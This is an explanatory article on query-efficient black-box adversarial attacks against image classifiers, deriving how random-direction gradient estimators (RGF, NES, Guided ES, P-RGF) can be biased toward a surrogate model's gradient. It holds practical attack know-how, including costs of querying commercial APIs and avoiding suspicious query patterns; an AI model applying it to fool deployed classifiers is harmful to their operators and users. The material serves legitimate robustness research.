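# Biasing Random Search Directions Toward Surrogate-Model Gradients in Black-Box Attacks

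## Estimating a classifier's gradient from queries, and what a second model adds

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier assigns it to the wrong class. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) credits Szegedy and co-authors with first reporting the effect in neural networks in 2013. Most later attacks rely on the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to its input. This gradient is a vector with one entry per pixel value, and it points in the direction in which the loss grows fastest. Anyone who has the model can compute it exactly. An attacker who can only submit images and read the answers, as with a commercial image-recognition service, has to estimate it, which takes many submissions because an ordinary image has hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

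The attacker may, however, have a different classifier trained for the same task. The attacker can compute this second model's gradient without access to the first model, and the two gradients are often slightly similar. Since the late 2010s, researchers have developed several ways to use the second gradient to guide the search for the first.

### The attack and its setting

Let x be a clean image, y its correct label and C the classifier under attack, called the target model. The attacker looks for an image x′ with C(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the perturbation budget ε limits how far x′ can be from x. Distance is commonly measured in the ℓ∞ norm, where ε caps the change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 norm, where ε caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular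 wrong class, which is harder.

A query is one evaluation of the target model on one input. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks by what a query returns. In the score-based setting, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the predicted class and usually needs more queries. Scores are enough to compute a loss f(x), a number that rises as the model loses confidence in the correct class. This loss can be the cross-entropy used in training or the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) uses the margin to test whether an attack has succeeded, which happens when the rival scores higher than the correct class.

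If the attacker could differentiate the target model, the standard way to raise f would be projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η g_t).

Here g_t is the gradient of f at the current image, scaled to length 1 (or, under the ℓ∞ norm, reduced to the signs of its entries), and η is the step size. The projection Π moves any image outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. The literature calls this "descent", although the attacker is increasing the loss. The step uses only the gradient's direction, so a black-box attacker can run the same procedure with an estimated direction ĝ in place of g_t.

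### From loss values to a gradient

Take any direction u of length 1 and a small number σ. To first order, f(x + σu) equals f(x) plus σ times the inner product u·∇f(x). Subtracting f(x) and dividing by σ gives the finite difference

(f(x + σu) − f(x)) / σ ≈ u·∇f(x),

so two queries reveal the slope of the loss along u. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, bound the error by Lσ/2, where L limits how quickly the gradient can change from point to point. A smaller σ is therefore better on paper. In practice a very small one runs into rounding and noise, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, point out.

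The simplest way to estimate the gradient is to measure the slope along each pixel value in turn. Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so its input has D = 268,203 dimensions. Estimating one gradient this way would take 268,204 queries, including one for f(x), and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

Random directions let the attacker stop early. The random gradient-free (RGF) estimator takes q directions u₁, …, u_q drawn uniformly from the sphere of unit vectors, measures the slope along each, and averages the directions with the slopes as weights:

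ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ ((f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x)) / σ) uᵢ.

This takes q + 1 queries, since all the differences share f(x). Each direction's weight is positive if the loss rises along it and negative if the loss falls, so downhill directions are reversed. Where the loss is close to linear, the estimate never points downhill, because its inner product with the true gradient is an average of squares.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) applied a closely related method, natural evolution strategies (NES), to this problem. The attacker draws Gaussian directions and estimates the gradient by querying the classifier forwards and backwards along each one. PGD with these estimates produced targeted adversarial examples against Inception-v3 for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries.

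### How good is an estimate from q random directions?

A linear loss f(x) = g·x gives an exact answer. Let g have length 1. The finite differences are then free of error, and ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (uᵢ·g) uᵢ. Since the length of ĝ is irrelevant, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, judge an estimator by the expected squared distance between g and bĝ, with b set to whatever non-negative number makes that distance smallest. Expanding the square and minimising over b leaves

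1 − (g·E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖².

The fraction on the right is the quality of the estimate. It closely approximates the expected squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, so a perfect estimate has quality 1 and a useless one has quality 0.

Both averages follow from symmetry. The squared entries of a unit vector sum to 1, and uniform sampling favours none of them, so (u·g)² averages 1/D. That gives g·E[ĝ] = 1/D. The squared length of ĝ expands into q² terms of the form (uᵢ·g)(uⱼ·g)(uᵢ·uⱼ), divided by q². The q terms in which i and j coincide average 1/D each. In the other q(q − 1) terms the two directions are independent, and because (u·g)u averages g/D, each of these terms averages 1/D². Together,

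E‖ĝ‖² = (1/q²)(q/D + q(q − 1)/D²) = (D + q − 1) / (qD²).

Dividing 1/D² by this gives a quality of q/(D + q − 1). If the attacker first makes the directions exactly perpendicular to one another, the expected squared cosine is q/D, according to the 2021 analysis by Cheng and colleagues. The difference is negligible when q is much smaller than D.

With D = 268,203 and q = 50, the quality is 50/268,252, or about 0.000186. The corresponding cosine is about 0.014, so a direction estimated from 50 queries is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of about 89.2 degrees.

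### Why that is enough to make progress

On a linear loss, a step along a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is c makes a fraction c of the progress that an equally long step along the gradient would. At c = 0.014 each step makes little progress, but progress accumulates faster than error. The components along the gradient all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The components perpendicular to the gradient come from independent random draws and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the length of their sum grows only as √T. The cosine between the total displacement and the gradient therefore improves as √T · c.

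In their 2019 experiments, Cheng and colleagues used pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget of √(0.001·D) (about 16.4), steps of length 2 and q = 50. Their plain RGF attack fooled Inception-v3 on 97.7% of images, and successful attacks averaged 1,309 queries, or roughly 26 steps. If the loss were linear, 26 such steps would move the image about 10.2 units from its starting point, but only 0.7 units along the true gradient. Real losses are not linear, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that moving a few percent of the budget along the true gradient is often enough to fool the classifier, even when most of the movement is in other directions.

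*Prior Convictions* contains a more direct test of how much error an attack tolerates. Ilyas and colleagues took a single large step along the signs of the gradient, with a randomly chosen 20% of the signs set correctly and the rest set at random. This step caused more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images to be misclassified. The experiment shows that one step can succeed with a poor estimate, but the vector used has a cosine of about 0.2 with the full sign vector, far above what 50 queries deliver. An attacker with a much worse estimate needs many steps.

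Curvature further reduces the progress made with a poor gradient estimate, which is why quality is measured by the squared cosine. On a curved loss, a long step in a mediocre direction can overshoot, so the best step length also shrinks in proportion to the cosine. Cheng and colleagues show that, for smooth convex functions, the guaranteed progress per step is then proportional to the squared cosine. The guarantee does not carry over to neural-network losses, which are not convex, but the squared cosine is still a reasonable way to compare estimators.

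### What a surrogate gradient is worth

A surrogate model is a classifier, other than the target, that the attacker holds and can differentiate. The transfer gradient v is the surrogate's input gradient scaled to length 1, and α is the cosine of the angle between v and the target's true gradient. The two gradients should be somewhat similar, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, but perhaps not very similar, since *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) describes the gradients of different models as nearly orthogonal.

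Even if α is only 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees, v is a useful guide in 268,203 dimensions, though it would be worthless in two or three. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√D, or 0.0019, so v's cosine is about 26 times larger. Its squared cosine is 0.0025, more than 13 times the 0.000186 for the estimate from 50 random queries. To match this with random directions alone, the attacker would have to query about 670 of them at every step. The transfer gradient requires no queries, just one forward and one backward pass on the attacker's own hardware.

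Better random sampling cannot close that gap. Ilyas and colleagues prove in *Prior Convictions* that NES comes close to the least-squares estimate of the gradient, which is optimal when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient, so any large saving has to come from such knowledge. Their bandit attack uses two sources of it. Successive gradients have a cosine of about 0.9, so the attacker carries a running estimate from one PGD step to the next. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker gives them a common value. Against Inception-v3 under the ℓ∞ norm, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the bandit attack failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES, and its successful attacks took an average of 1,117 queries, compared with 1,735. Both attacks remain in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026)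 adapts them, along with four other score-based attacks, to estimate the gradient its method needs. A surrogate model is a third source of prior knowledge, and an attacker can combine it with the other two.

### Trusting the surrogate completely, or not at all

An attacker who trusts the surrogate completely puts v into the PGD step and never queries the target during the search. This transfer attack sometimes works at once, but nothing corrects it when v leads to an image the target still classifies correctly. The surrogate is also likely to make similar errors at neighbouring images, so the sideways parts of its steps need not cancel as random errors would. If v never changes, the total displacement keeps a cosine of 0.05 however many steps the attacker takes. On a linear loss, the displacement built from 50-query estimates starts at 0.014 and passes 0.05 after 14 steps. *Perturbing Across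 the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) observes that results vary a good deal with the pair of models, and Ilyas and colleagues note in their NES paper that transfer is especially unreliable for targeted attacks.

An attacker who ignores the surrogate usually succeeds eventually, but the attack can take many queries. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* says that estimating gradients properly can take up to tens of thousands of queries per image. When the NES paper appeared, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand predictions beyond the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would have cost about $2,400. Rate limits also slow the attacker down, and thousands of near-identical images may look suspicious to the operator.

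The methods that combine queries with a surrogate differ mainly in where v enters the estimate. In Guided Evolutionary Strategies, a general optimisation method, the user draws random directions from a distribution stretched along surrogate gradients. In P-RGF, the main method of the 2019 paper by Cheng and colleagues, every sampled direction has a share λ of its squared length along v, and the attacker computes the best λ from an estimate of α. Gradient averaging, an alternative from the same paper, samples directions uniformly and blends v into the finished estimate. The Subspace Attack of Yan and colleagues searches only within the space spanned by surrogate gradients. The projection estimator uses one query to measure the slope along v and combines it with the slopes along random directions perpendicular to v. The Biased Boundary Attack uses surrogate gradients in the hard-label setting,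 with a strength the attacker fixes in advance. Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), also needs only labels and uses a separate binary search to determine the weight of each surrogate gradient.

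## Guided Evolutionary Strategies: stretching the search distribution along surrogate gradients

Guided Evolutionary Strategies (Guided ES) minimises a function whose gradient is unavailable or impractical to compute, using a vector that is correlated with the gradient and easier to compute. Maheswaranathan, Metz and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Guided evolutionary strategies*, which first circulated in 2018. They intended it for problems such as training networks with discrete variables, and did not test attacks on classifiers. Cheng and colleagues describe it as similar to their own P-RGF but independent of it. Both methods sample random directions more densely around a surrogate gradient, and the Guided ES paper analyses the benefits and drawbacks of doing so.

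The method minimises f, so an attacker who wants to raise a loss would set f to the negative of that loss. The number of dimensions, n, is the same as D in the previous section when the target is an image classifier.

### The search distribution

The starting point is ordinary evolutionary strategies, or vanilla ES, in which the user, as in NES, evaluates f on both sides of the current point along each random direction u. With P such pairs of evaluations, the estimate is

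ĝ = (β / 2σP) Σᵢ (f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)) uᵢ,

where β sets the overall length. A pair costs two queries. In return, the curvature of f cancels out of the difference, so on a quadratic function the estimate is exactly (β/P) Σᵢ (uᵢ·∇f) uᵢ.

Guided ES changes only the distribution of u. The user collects k surrogate gradients, for example those from the last k steps, and computes k perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. These vectors form the columns of an n × k matrix U, and the space they span is the guiding subspace. The directions then come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

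Σ = (w/n) I + ((1 − w)/k) UUᵀ.

The first term spreads variance evenly over all n dimensions, and the second adds variance only inside the guiding subspace. The trade-off parameter w (α in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the surrogate has no influence and the method is vanilla ES, while at w = 0 every search direction lies inside the subspace.

Sampling from this distribution does not require the n × n matrix, which for an image would have about 72 billion entries. The user draws a vector z of n independent standard normal numbers and a vector z′ of k more, and sets

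u = √(w/n) z + √((1 − w)/k) Uz′.

The expected squared length of u is 1, with the first term contributing w and the second 1 − w. With a single surrogate gradient v, the average share of the squared length along v is 1 − w + w/n. This share corresponds to the mixing weight λ, but Guided ES fixes it only on average. At w = 1/2 and n = 268,203, λ is almost exactly one half, and the standard deviation of u along v is about 518 times its standard deviation in any perpendicular direction.

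### Why the bias is "safe"

Stretching the distribution biases the estimate. The average of (u·∇f)u is Σ∇f, so the expected estimate is βΣ∇f, which leans toward the guiding subspace and away from the true gradient. The lean could be dangerous if it ever turned the estimate against the gradient, but it cannot. Let ρ be the length of the shadow that the true gradient, scaled to length 1, casts on the guiding subspace. It is 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if the gradient lies inside it, and with a single surrogate gradient it is |α|. The inner product of the expected estimate with the true gradient is then

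β‖∇f‖² (w/n + (1 − w)ρ²/k),

which is never negative. Subtracting the expected estimate from x is therefore a move downhill, or at worst no move at all, which happens only if w = 0 and the gradient is perpendicular to the subspace. Maheswaranathan and colleagues call this "safe" bias. On a quadratic function the same holds for every single estimate, for the same reason as with the RGF estimator.

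Following the surrogate gradient directly means stepping along v, which is the wrong way if α is negative. In Guided ES the sign of v doesn't matter, because v and −v span the same line and the queries determine which direction along it is downhill.

The guarantee covers only the direction of a step. A step that is too long can still overshoot, and a heavily biased estimate may make little progress. Suppose α is 0.05, w is 1/2 and the input is an image with 268,203 dimensions. The covariance multiplies the gradient's component along v by about 0.5 and the components perpendicular to v by about 0.0000019. The expected estimate is then practically parallel to v, so its cosine with the true gradient stays at about 0.05 however many pairs the user queries, a limit that uniform random directions do not impose.

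### Bias, variance and their sum

To choose w and β, Maheswaranathan and colleagues minimise the expected squared distance between ĝ and ∇f, divided by ‖∇f‖². This error is the sum of a squared bias and a variance. Both are easiest to read in terms of the variance of u in a single direction, which is a = w/n outside the guiding subspace and c = w/n + (1 − w)/k inside it. The true gradient has a fraction ρ² of its squared length inside and 1 − ρ² outside. The squared bias is

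(1 − ρ²)(1 − βa)² + ρ²(1 − βc)²,

and the variance of an estimate from one pair is

β² [(1 − ρ²)(a + a²) + ρ²(c + c²)].

The bias disappears only if βa and βc both equal 1, which requires an unstretched distribution (w = 1) and β = n. The estimate's variance is then n + 1, so for an image the typical error is about 518 times as long as the gradient. Lowering w moves the search distribution's variance from the many directions outside the subspace, where most samples contain noise, to the few directions inside it. Using more pairs reduces the estimate's variance in proportion to 1/P but leaves the bias unchanged.

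Write s for the average of a and c, with weights 1 − ρ² and ρ², and m for the same average of a² and c². The two terms then add up to

1 − 2βs + β²(s + 2m).

The best scale is β = s/(s + 2m), which leaves an error of 1 − s²/(s + 2m). The fraction s²/(s + 2m) is the quality of the estimate, as defined in the previous section, so the w that minimises the error also maximises the quality.

Minimising this error gives the fastest descent in a simple case. If f(x) = ½‖x‖² and the user subtracts the whole estimate from x, the expected loss after the step is half the expected squared error of the estimate. However, this criterion covers only one step and does not account for whether the errors of successive steps cancel.

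### Two thresholds

The paper replaces w and β with the products wβ and (1 − w)β. This makes the error a convex quadratic function of two non-negative numbers, and standard optimisation theory then shows when one of them should be zero. The answer depends on how ρ compares with two thresholds:

- If ρ is below √(k/n), the best choice is w = 1, which ignores the surrogate.
- If ρ is above √((k + 4)/(n + 4)), the best choice is w = 0, which samples only inside the guiding subspace.
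- Between the two values, the best w lies strictly between 0 and 1.

At the lower threshold, the guiding subspace is no better than a random k-dimensional subspace, which contains on average a fraction k/n of the gradient's squared length. A subspace that does no better than this contains no useful information, and concentrating samples there only neglects the other directions. The upper threshold is higher because searching only within the subspace loses any part of the gradient that lies outside it. For one surrogate gradient in a high-dimensional space, ρ² must be about five times that of a random direction to justify this loss.

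Maheswaranathan and colleagues illustrate the intermediate case with n = 100, k = 3 and ρ = 0.23. The thresholds are 0.17 and 0.26, and minimising the error gives w ≈ 0.54 and β ≈ 0.83. This mixture has a quality of 0.0112, compared with 0.0098 for w = 1 and 0.0106 for w = 0, so it is only slightly better than either extreme.

For one surrogate gradient and an Inception-v3 image, k = 1 and n = 268,203, so the thresholds are about 0.0019 and 0.0043. If the transfer gradient has a cosine of 0.05, that is more than eleven times the upper threshold, so the formula puts all the weight on that gradient. Guided ES would then use its two queries to determine whether the loss falls along v or −v, and step in that direction.

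This recommendation applies to a single pair of queries, the case for which the paper derives its thresholds. One random direction in 268,203 dimensions gives so little information about the gradient that adding it to v does more harm than good. Fifty directions give more, so the upper threshold should rise with the number of queries. Cheng and colleagues later derived a closed-form λ* that includes the number of queries for use in attacks.

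### A fixed weight of one half

Applying the thresholds requires a value for ρ, which is unknown in practice because computing it requires the true gradient. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set w = 1/2 and β = 2 in all their experiments and report that these values work well. They leave estimating ρ during optimisation, and adjusting w to match, to future work.

Their error formula shows why one half is a sensible compromise. The table gives the quality, in millionths, of a one-pair estimate for k = 1 and n = 268,203, first for a surrogate whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.05 and then for one perpendicular to it.

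| Trade-off parameter | Quality at α = 0.05 | Quality at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (ignore the surrogate) | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| w = 1/2 (the default) | 626 | 1.9 |
| w = 0 (only the surrogate) | 833 | 0 |

With the useful surrogate, the default w = 1/2 achieves three quarters of the best possible quality, about 168 times that of vanilla ES. With the useless one, it loses half the quality of vanilla ES, while w = 0 makes no progress. A user who cannot tell whether the surrogate is useful therefore risks little by choosing w = 1/2. This argument weakens as the number of pairs grows, because variance then matters less but the bias of a fixed w = 1/2 remains.

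The figure of 833 understates how good w = 0 is in this example. An estimate confined to the line through v has a squared cosine of 0.0025, or 2,500 millionths. But Gaussian directions vary in length, and this variation increases the error in the formula, which divides the quality by three, to 833. The variation does not affect an attacker who rescales every step to a fixed length. P-RGF avoids it by using directions of length 1.

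The default scale, β = 2, is larger than the formula's best β, which is always below 1. At β = 2 the expected squared error is 1 + 8m, slightly more than the error of an estimate that is always zero. This does no harm in plain gradient descent, because β only multiplies the learning rate, which the user has to tune anyway.

Several later methods replace the fixed weight. *Self-Guided Evolution Strategies with Historical Estimated Gradients* (Liu, 2020) builds the subspace from past gradient estimates and adjusts its importance during the search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), a survey, reports that this method outperformed both Guided ES and vanilla ES. *From Complexity to Simplicity* (2019) also lets the dimension of the subspace vary and estimates how much to explore outside it. *Improving Gradient Estimation in Evolutionary Strategies With Past Descent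 Directions* (Meier, 2019) presents an estimator that needs no information about the surrogate's quality and is similar to the projection estimator used in attacks.

### Tests on problems with known flaws in the gradient

The first experiment in the Guided ES paper is a linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 2,000 randomly drawn data points. The true gradient is easy to compute, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues could corrupt it in a controlled way. They added two random vectors to it, each as long as the gradient. They kept the direction of one fixed throughout the run, to act as a systematic bias, and redrew the other at every step. Because the three vectors are equally long and nearly perpendicular, their sum, which serves as the surrogate gradient, initially has a cosine of about 0.58 with the true gradient.

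The paper compares Guided ES with vanilla ES, gradient descent along the surrogate, and CMA-ES, an established method that adapts its search distribution based on the history of the search. Each method ran for 10,000 steps from 10 random seeds, with a learning rate chosen from 17 values between 0.00001 and 1. Guided ES used the last 10 surrogate gradients and one pair of evaluations per step. The paper plots the loss over time and reports that, across its example problems, Guided ES improved on both vanilla ES and methods that follow the surrogate directly.

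Following the surrogate can fail in the regression because the fixed bias always has the same length as the true gradient, so the two cancel wherever the gradient points exactly against the bias. Only noise remains in the surrogate there, and gradient descent can stall even though the loss could still fall. Guided ES keeps measuring the loss, and its estimates still point downhill even when the guiding subspace is no better than random. But the experiment favors the surrogate much more than an attack on an image classifier would. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.12, and a surrogate with a cosine of 0.58 is far above both.

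In a second experiment, a small neural network had to choose the learning rate for another optimisation, a 10-parameter regression that ran for 15 steps of gradient descent. Its input was the 10 eigenvalues describing the regression's curvature, and it had three hidden layers of 32 units, or roughly 2,500 weights. The true objective was the loss after all 15 steps. Differentiating through 15 steps takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut, used here, is to take the surrogate gradient from the loss after only one step. This surrogate is biased because the best learning rate for one step may not be the best for 15.

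The researchers track how far the network's chosen learning rate was from the known optimum under Guided ES, vanilla ES and descent along the one-step surrogate gradient, over 10 seeds. They tuned each method's step size between 0.00001 and 10, choosing 0.5 for Guided ES, 0.3 for surrogate descent and 10 for vanilla ES. Because 10 was the top of the range, vanilla ES might have done better with a larger step size, so its disadvantage in this comparison is somewhat uncertain.

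A third experiment comes closest to an attack with a surrogate model. The target was a quadratic function with its minimum at a random point, and the surrogate was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The network was trained on recent evaluations to predict the target's values, and its gradient with respect to the input served as the single guiding direction. An untrained network gives poor gradients, and their quality varied widely during the run, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues report that Guided ES still made consistent progress. An attacker's surrogate, by contrast, is usually a classifier already trained on images rather than on the target's answers.

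### A first trial in black-box attacks

*Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (Ruan, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) applied Guided ES to black-box attacks as a comparison for its own method, which trains one neural network to choose the sampling distribution and another to make the updates. Instead of using a surrogate model, it defined the guiding subspace with the gradient estimate and the update from the previous step. The targets were classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs with 3,072 pixel values each). Each gradient estimate used 20 random directions on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

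Guided ES sped up the attack on MNIST, though much less than the trained sampling network did, and it had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10. This is weak evidence against the method because, if their code matches the formula they print, Ruan and colleagues tested a distribution that was hardly stretched. Their printed covariance is wI + (1 − w)UUᵀ, which omits the original formula's divisions by n and k. They found that a trade-off parameter of w = 0.5 worked best. In the original formula, that value places about half of the expected squared length inside the guiding subspace. In the printed formula, it places about 0.5% there on MNIST and 0.13% on CIFAR-10, only about twice the share that uniform sampling would give.

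## P-RGF: deriving the optimal weight on the surrogate gradient

In Guided ES, the user sets the weight on the surrogate gradient, and the default is one half regardless of how good the surrogate is. P-RGF, the prior-guided random gradient-free method, calculates the weight from three numbers: the dimension D of the input, the number q of directions that the attacker will query, and the cosine α between the transfer gradient v and the target's true gradient. Cheng and colleagues presented P-RGF at NeurIPS in 2019. Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2022) call the method "biased sampling" in a later journal article, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks Guided by a Transfer-based Prior*.

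The calculated weight is the main new element of the method. One reviewer, in a report published by NeurIPS (2019), objected that the Biased Boundary Attack already used a surrogate gradient in almost the same form, and that only the adaptive weight was different. Cheng and colleagues also identify the weight as the difference between the two methods.

### A loss that ignores the length of the estimate

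To compare weights, Cheng and colleagues need a measure of error. The expected squared distance between the estimate ĝ and the true gradient ∇f, which an earlier query-based attack called AutoZOOM uses, ranks estimates badly for an attacker. PGD rescales every estimate to a fixed length before taking a step, so an estimate that points exactly along the gradient but is ten times too long would be perfect. Its squared error is nevertheless 81‖∇f‖², while an estimate of zero, which would be useless, has an error of only ‖∇f‖².

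The loss from the first section avoids this problem by rescaling the estimate with the best non-negative factor b before measuring the distance:

L(ĝ) = min_{b ≥ 0} E‖∇f − bĝ‖².

The factor b cannot be negative, because a negative b would reverse an estimate that points the wrong way, and it would then score as a good one. The same b applies to every random draw, so variation in the length of ĝ between draws adds to L, even though PGD removes that variation. The quality defined in the first section therefore only approximates the expected squared cosine.

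Minimising L therefore means choosing the distribution of directions that maximises the quality (g·E[ĝ])² / E‖ĝ‖², where g is again the true gradient scaled to length 1.

### Theorem 1: only the covariance matters

Suppose the attacker draws q independent directions u₁, …, u_q from some distribution of unit vectors, which need not be uniform, and forms the RGF estimate ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ (uᵢ·g)uᵢ. Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper expresses the quality of this estimate through a single D × D matrix,

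C = E[uuᵀ].

(This C is not the classifier C of the first section.) For any unit vector a, aᵀCa is the average squared component of the sampled directions along a. C is their covariance matrix without the mean subtracted, and in P-RGF that mean is not zero.

The proof needs two averages. A single term of the estimate is (u·g)u, which equals uuᵀg, so its average is Cg. The average of q such terms is also Cg, and

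g·E[ĝ] = gᵀCg.

The squared length of a single term is (u·g)²‖u‖². Since u has length 1, this is just (u·g)², with average gᵀCg. Expanding the squared length of the whole estimate gives q terms of this kind, plus q(q − 1) products of two different terms. Different directions are independent, so each product averages (Cg)·(Cg), or gᵀC²g. Dividing by q² leaves

E‖ĝ‖² = (1/q) gᵀCg + (1 − 1/q) gᵀC²g,

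and therefore

quality = (gᵀCg)² / [(1/q) gᵀCg + (1 − 1/q) gᵀC²g].

As a check, uniform sampling has C = I/D, so gᵀCg = 1/D and gᵀC²g = 1/D², which gives the same quality as before, q/(D + q − 1).

The calculation assumes that the finite differences are exact, as they are for a linear loss. Cheng and colleagues prove that the same expression holds as σ approaches zero for any loss that is differentiable at x. A neural network's loss is usually differentiable there, but the expression is only approximate for an actual estimate, which uses a finite σ.

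By Theorem 1, two distributions with the same C give estimates of the same quality, so the attacker only has to choose a matrix rather than search over all distributions on a sphere in 268,203 dimensions. The theorem also shows when stretching the distribution harms the estimate. With a single query, q = 1, the second term of the denominator disappears and the quality is gᵀCg. The attacker then wants each direction to lie as close to the gradient as possible, and bias does no separate harm. With very many queries, the first term disappears and the quality becomes the squared cosine of the angle between g and Cg. Averaging has removed the random error, and the remaining error comes from the tilt that C gives to the expected estimate. The best distribution should therefore be less stretched when the attacker uses more queries.

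### A cone of directions around the transfer gradient

C is a symmetric matrix, so it has D perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the average share of a sampled direction's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. None of these shares can be negative, and they add up to 1 because every direction has length 1. An attacker who knew g would put the whole share on g and get a quality of 1 from one query, but the attacker knows only v.

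Cheng and colleagues make v one of the eigenvectors and give it the eigenvalue λ, the mixing weight. The attacker has no reason to prefer any of the remaining D − 1 directions, so they split the rest equally:

C = λvvᵀ + ((1 − λ)/(D − 1)) (I − vvᵀ).

The matrix I − vvᵀ removes a vector's component along v. At λ = 1/D, all shares are equal and the sampling is uniform. A larger λ biases the sampled directions toward v, and λ = 0 makes them all perpendicular to v.

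To draw a direction with this covariance, the attacker computes

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r,

where r is a random unit vector perpendicular to v. Getting r takes three operations: draw a vector ξ uniformly from the unit sphere, subtract its component (ξ·v)v, and rescale what is left to length 1. Because v and r are perpendicular, the squared length of u is λ + (1 − λ) = 1.

Multiplying out uuᵀ confirms the covariance. The product of √λ·v with itself contributes λvvᵀ. The cross terms between v and r average to zero because r and −r are equally likely. The matrix rrᵀ averages to (I − vvᵀ)/(D − 1) because r is equally likely to point in any direction in the (D − 1)-dimensional subspace orthogonal to v.

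In P-RGF every sampled direction u has exactly the share λ along the surrogate gradient v, whereas in Guided ES with a single surrogate gradient the share equals its target only on average. The P-RGF directions therefore all lie on a cone around v, and the angle between the cone's axis and its side has cosine √λ. The cone opens only toward v, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because replacing u by −u also changes the sign of the slope u·g and leaves (u·g)u unchanged. For the same reason, the sign of v doesn't matter as long as the attacker queries the sampled directions.

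### Solving for λ

The true gradient g has a component α along v, and the rest of it, with squared length 1 − α², is perpendicular to v. Substituting the chosen C into the two quantities of Theorem 1 gives

N = gᵀCg = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1),

M = gᵀC²g = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²,

and the quality, as a function of λ, is

F(λ) = qN² / (N + (q − 1)M).

F depends on α only through α², which confirms that the sign of v does not matter here. At the ends of the range, F(0) = q(1 − α²)/(D + q − 2) and F(1) = α².

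The best λ is either at one of these ends or at a point between them where the derivative of F is zero. The derivative is zero in two places. One is where N = 0, but there the quality itself is zero, and the λ in question lies outside the interval from 0 to 1. At the other, with primes for derivatives with respect to λ,

NN′ = (q − 1)(NM′ − 2N′M).

Both sides look quadratic in λ, but most of the terms on the right cancel. With the denominators cleared, the condition becomes

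(α²D − 1)(λ(α²D − 1) + 1 − α²) = 2(q − 1)α²(1 − α²)(λD − 1).

This equation is linear in λ. The paper's proof goes straight to the solution, but the intermediate form is worth having because it shows how λ behaves. Collecting the terms in λ yields the closed formula of Cheng and colleagues:

λ₁ = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1).

The value λ₁ lies strictly between 0 and 1 only for a limited range of α². Outside the range, comparing F(0) with F(1) settles the matter. The optimal weight λ* thus has three regimes:

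- If α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2), then λ* = 0, and every sampled direction is perpendicular to v.
- If 1/(D + 2q − 2) < α² < (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), then λ* = λ₁.
- If α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), then λ* = 1, and every sampled direction is v itself.

The regime with λ* = 0 hardly matters in practice. It applies when v is a slightly worse guess than a typical random vector, so excluding v removes one nearly useless dimension out of D. For an image with 268,203 dimensions, this improves the quality by less than one part in 250,000.

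In the middle regime, the mixture always beats both extremes, λ = 0 and λ = 1. Cheng and colleagues show this by writing F(λ₁) − F(0) and F(λ₁) − F(1) as fractions with a positive denominator and a square in the numerator. In the comparison with λ = 1, the square is (α²(D + 2q − 2) − (2q − 1))². It is zero at the upper threshold and, because it is a square, very small just below it. An attacker whose surrogate is almost good enough to use alone therefore gains little by mixing in random directions.

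### How the weight depends on α and q

The linear equation explains most of the behaviour of λ*. For λ between 0 and 1, the second factor on the left is positive, so α²D − 1 and λD − 1 must have the same sign. The transfer gradient therefore gets more weight than the uniform share 1/D exactly when its squared cosine α² is above 1/D, the average for a random direction.

For a v that passes this test, the equation can be rearranged so that q appears only on the right:

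(λD − 1) / (λ(α²D − 1) + 1 − α²) = (α²D − 1) / (2(q − 1)α²(1 − α²)).

The left side grows with λ. Raising q makes the right side smaller, so λ has to fall, and it approaches 1/D as q grows without limit. Raising α² makes the right side larger and, at any given λ, the left side smaller, and both changes require a larger λ. Cheng and colleagues prove the same two facts with a longer argument.

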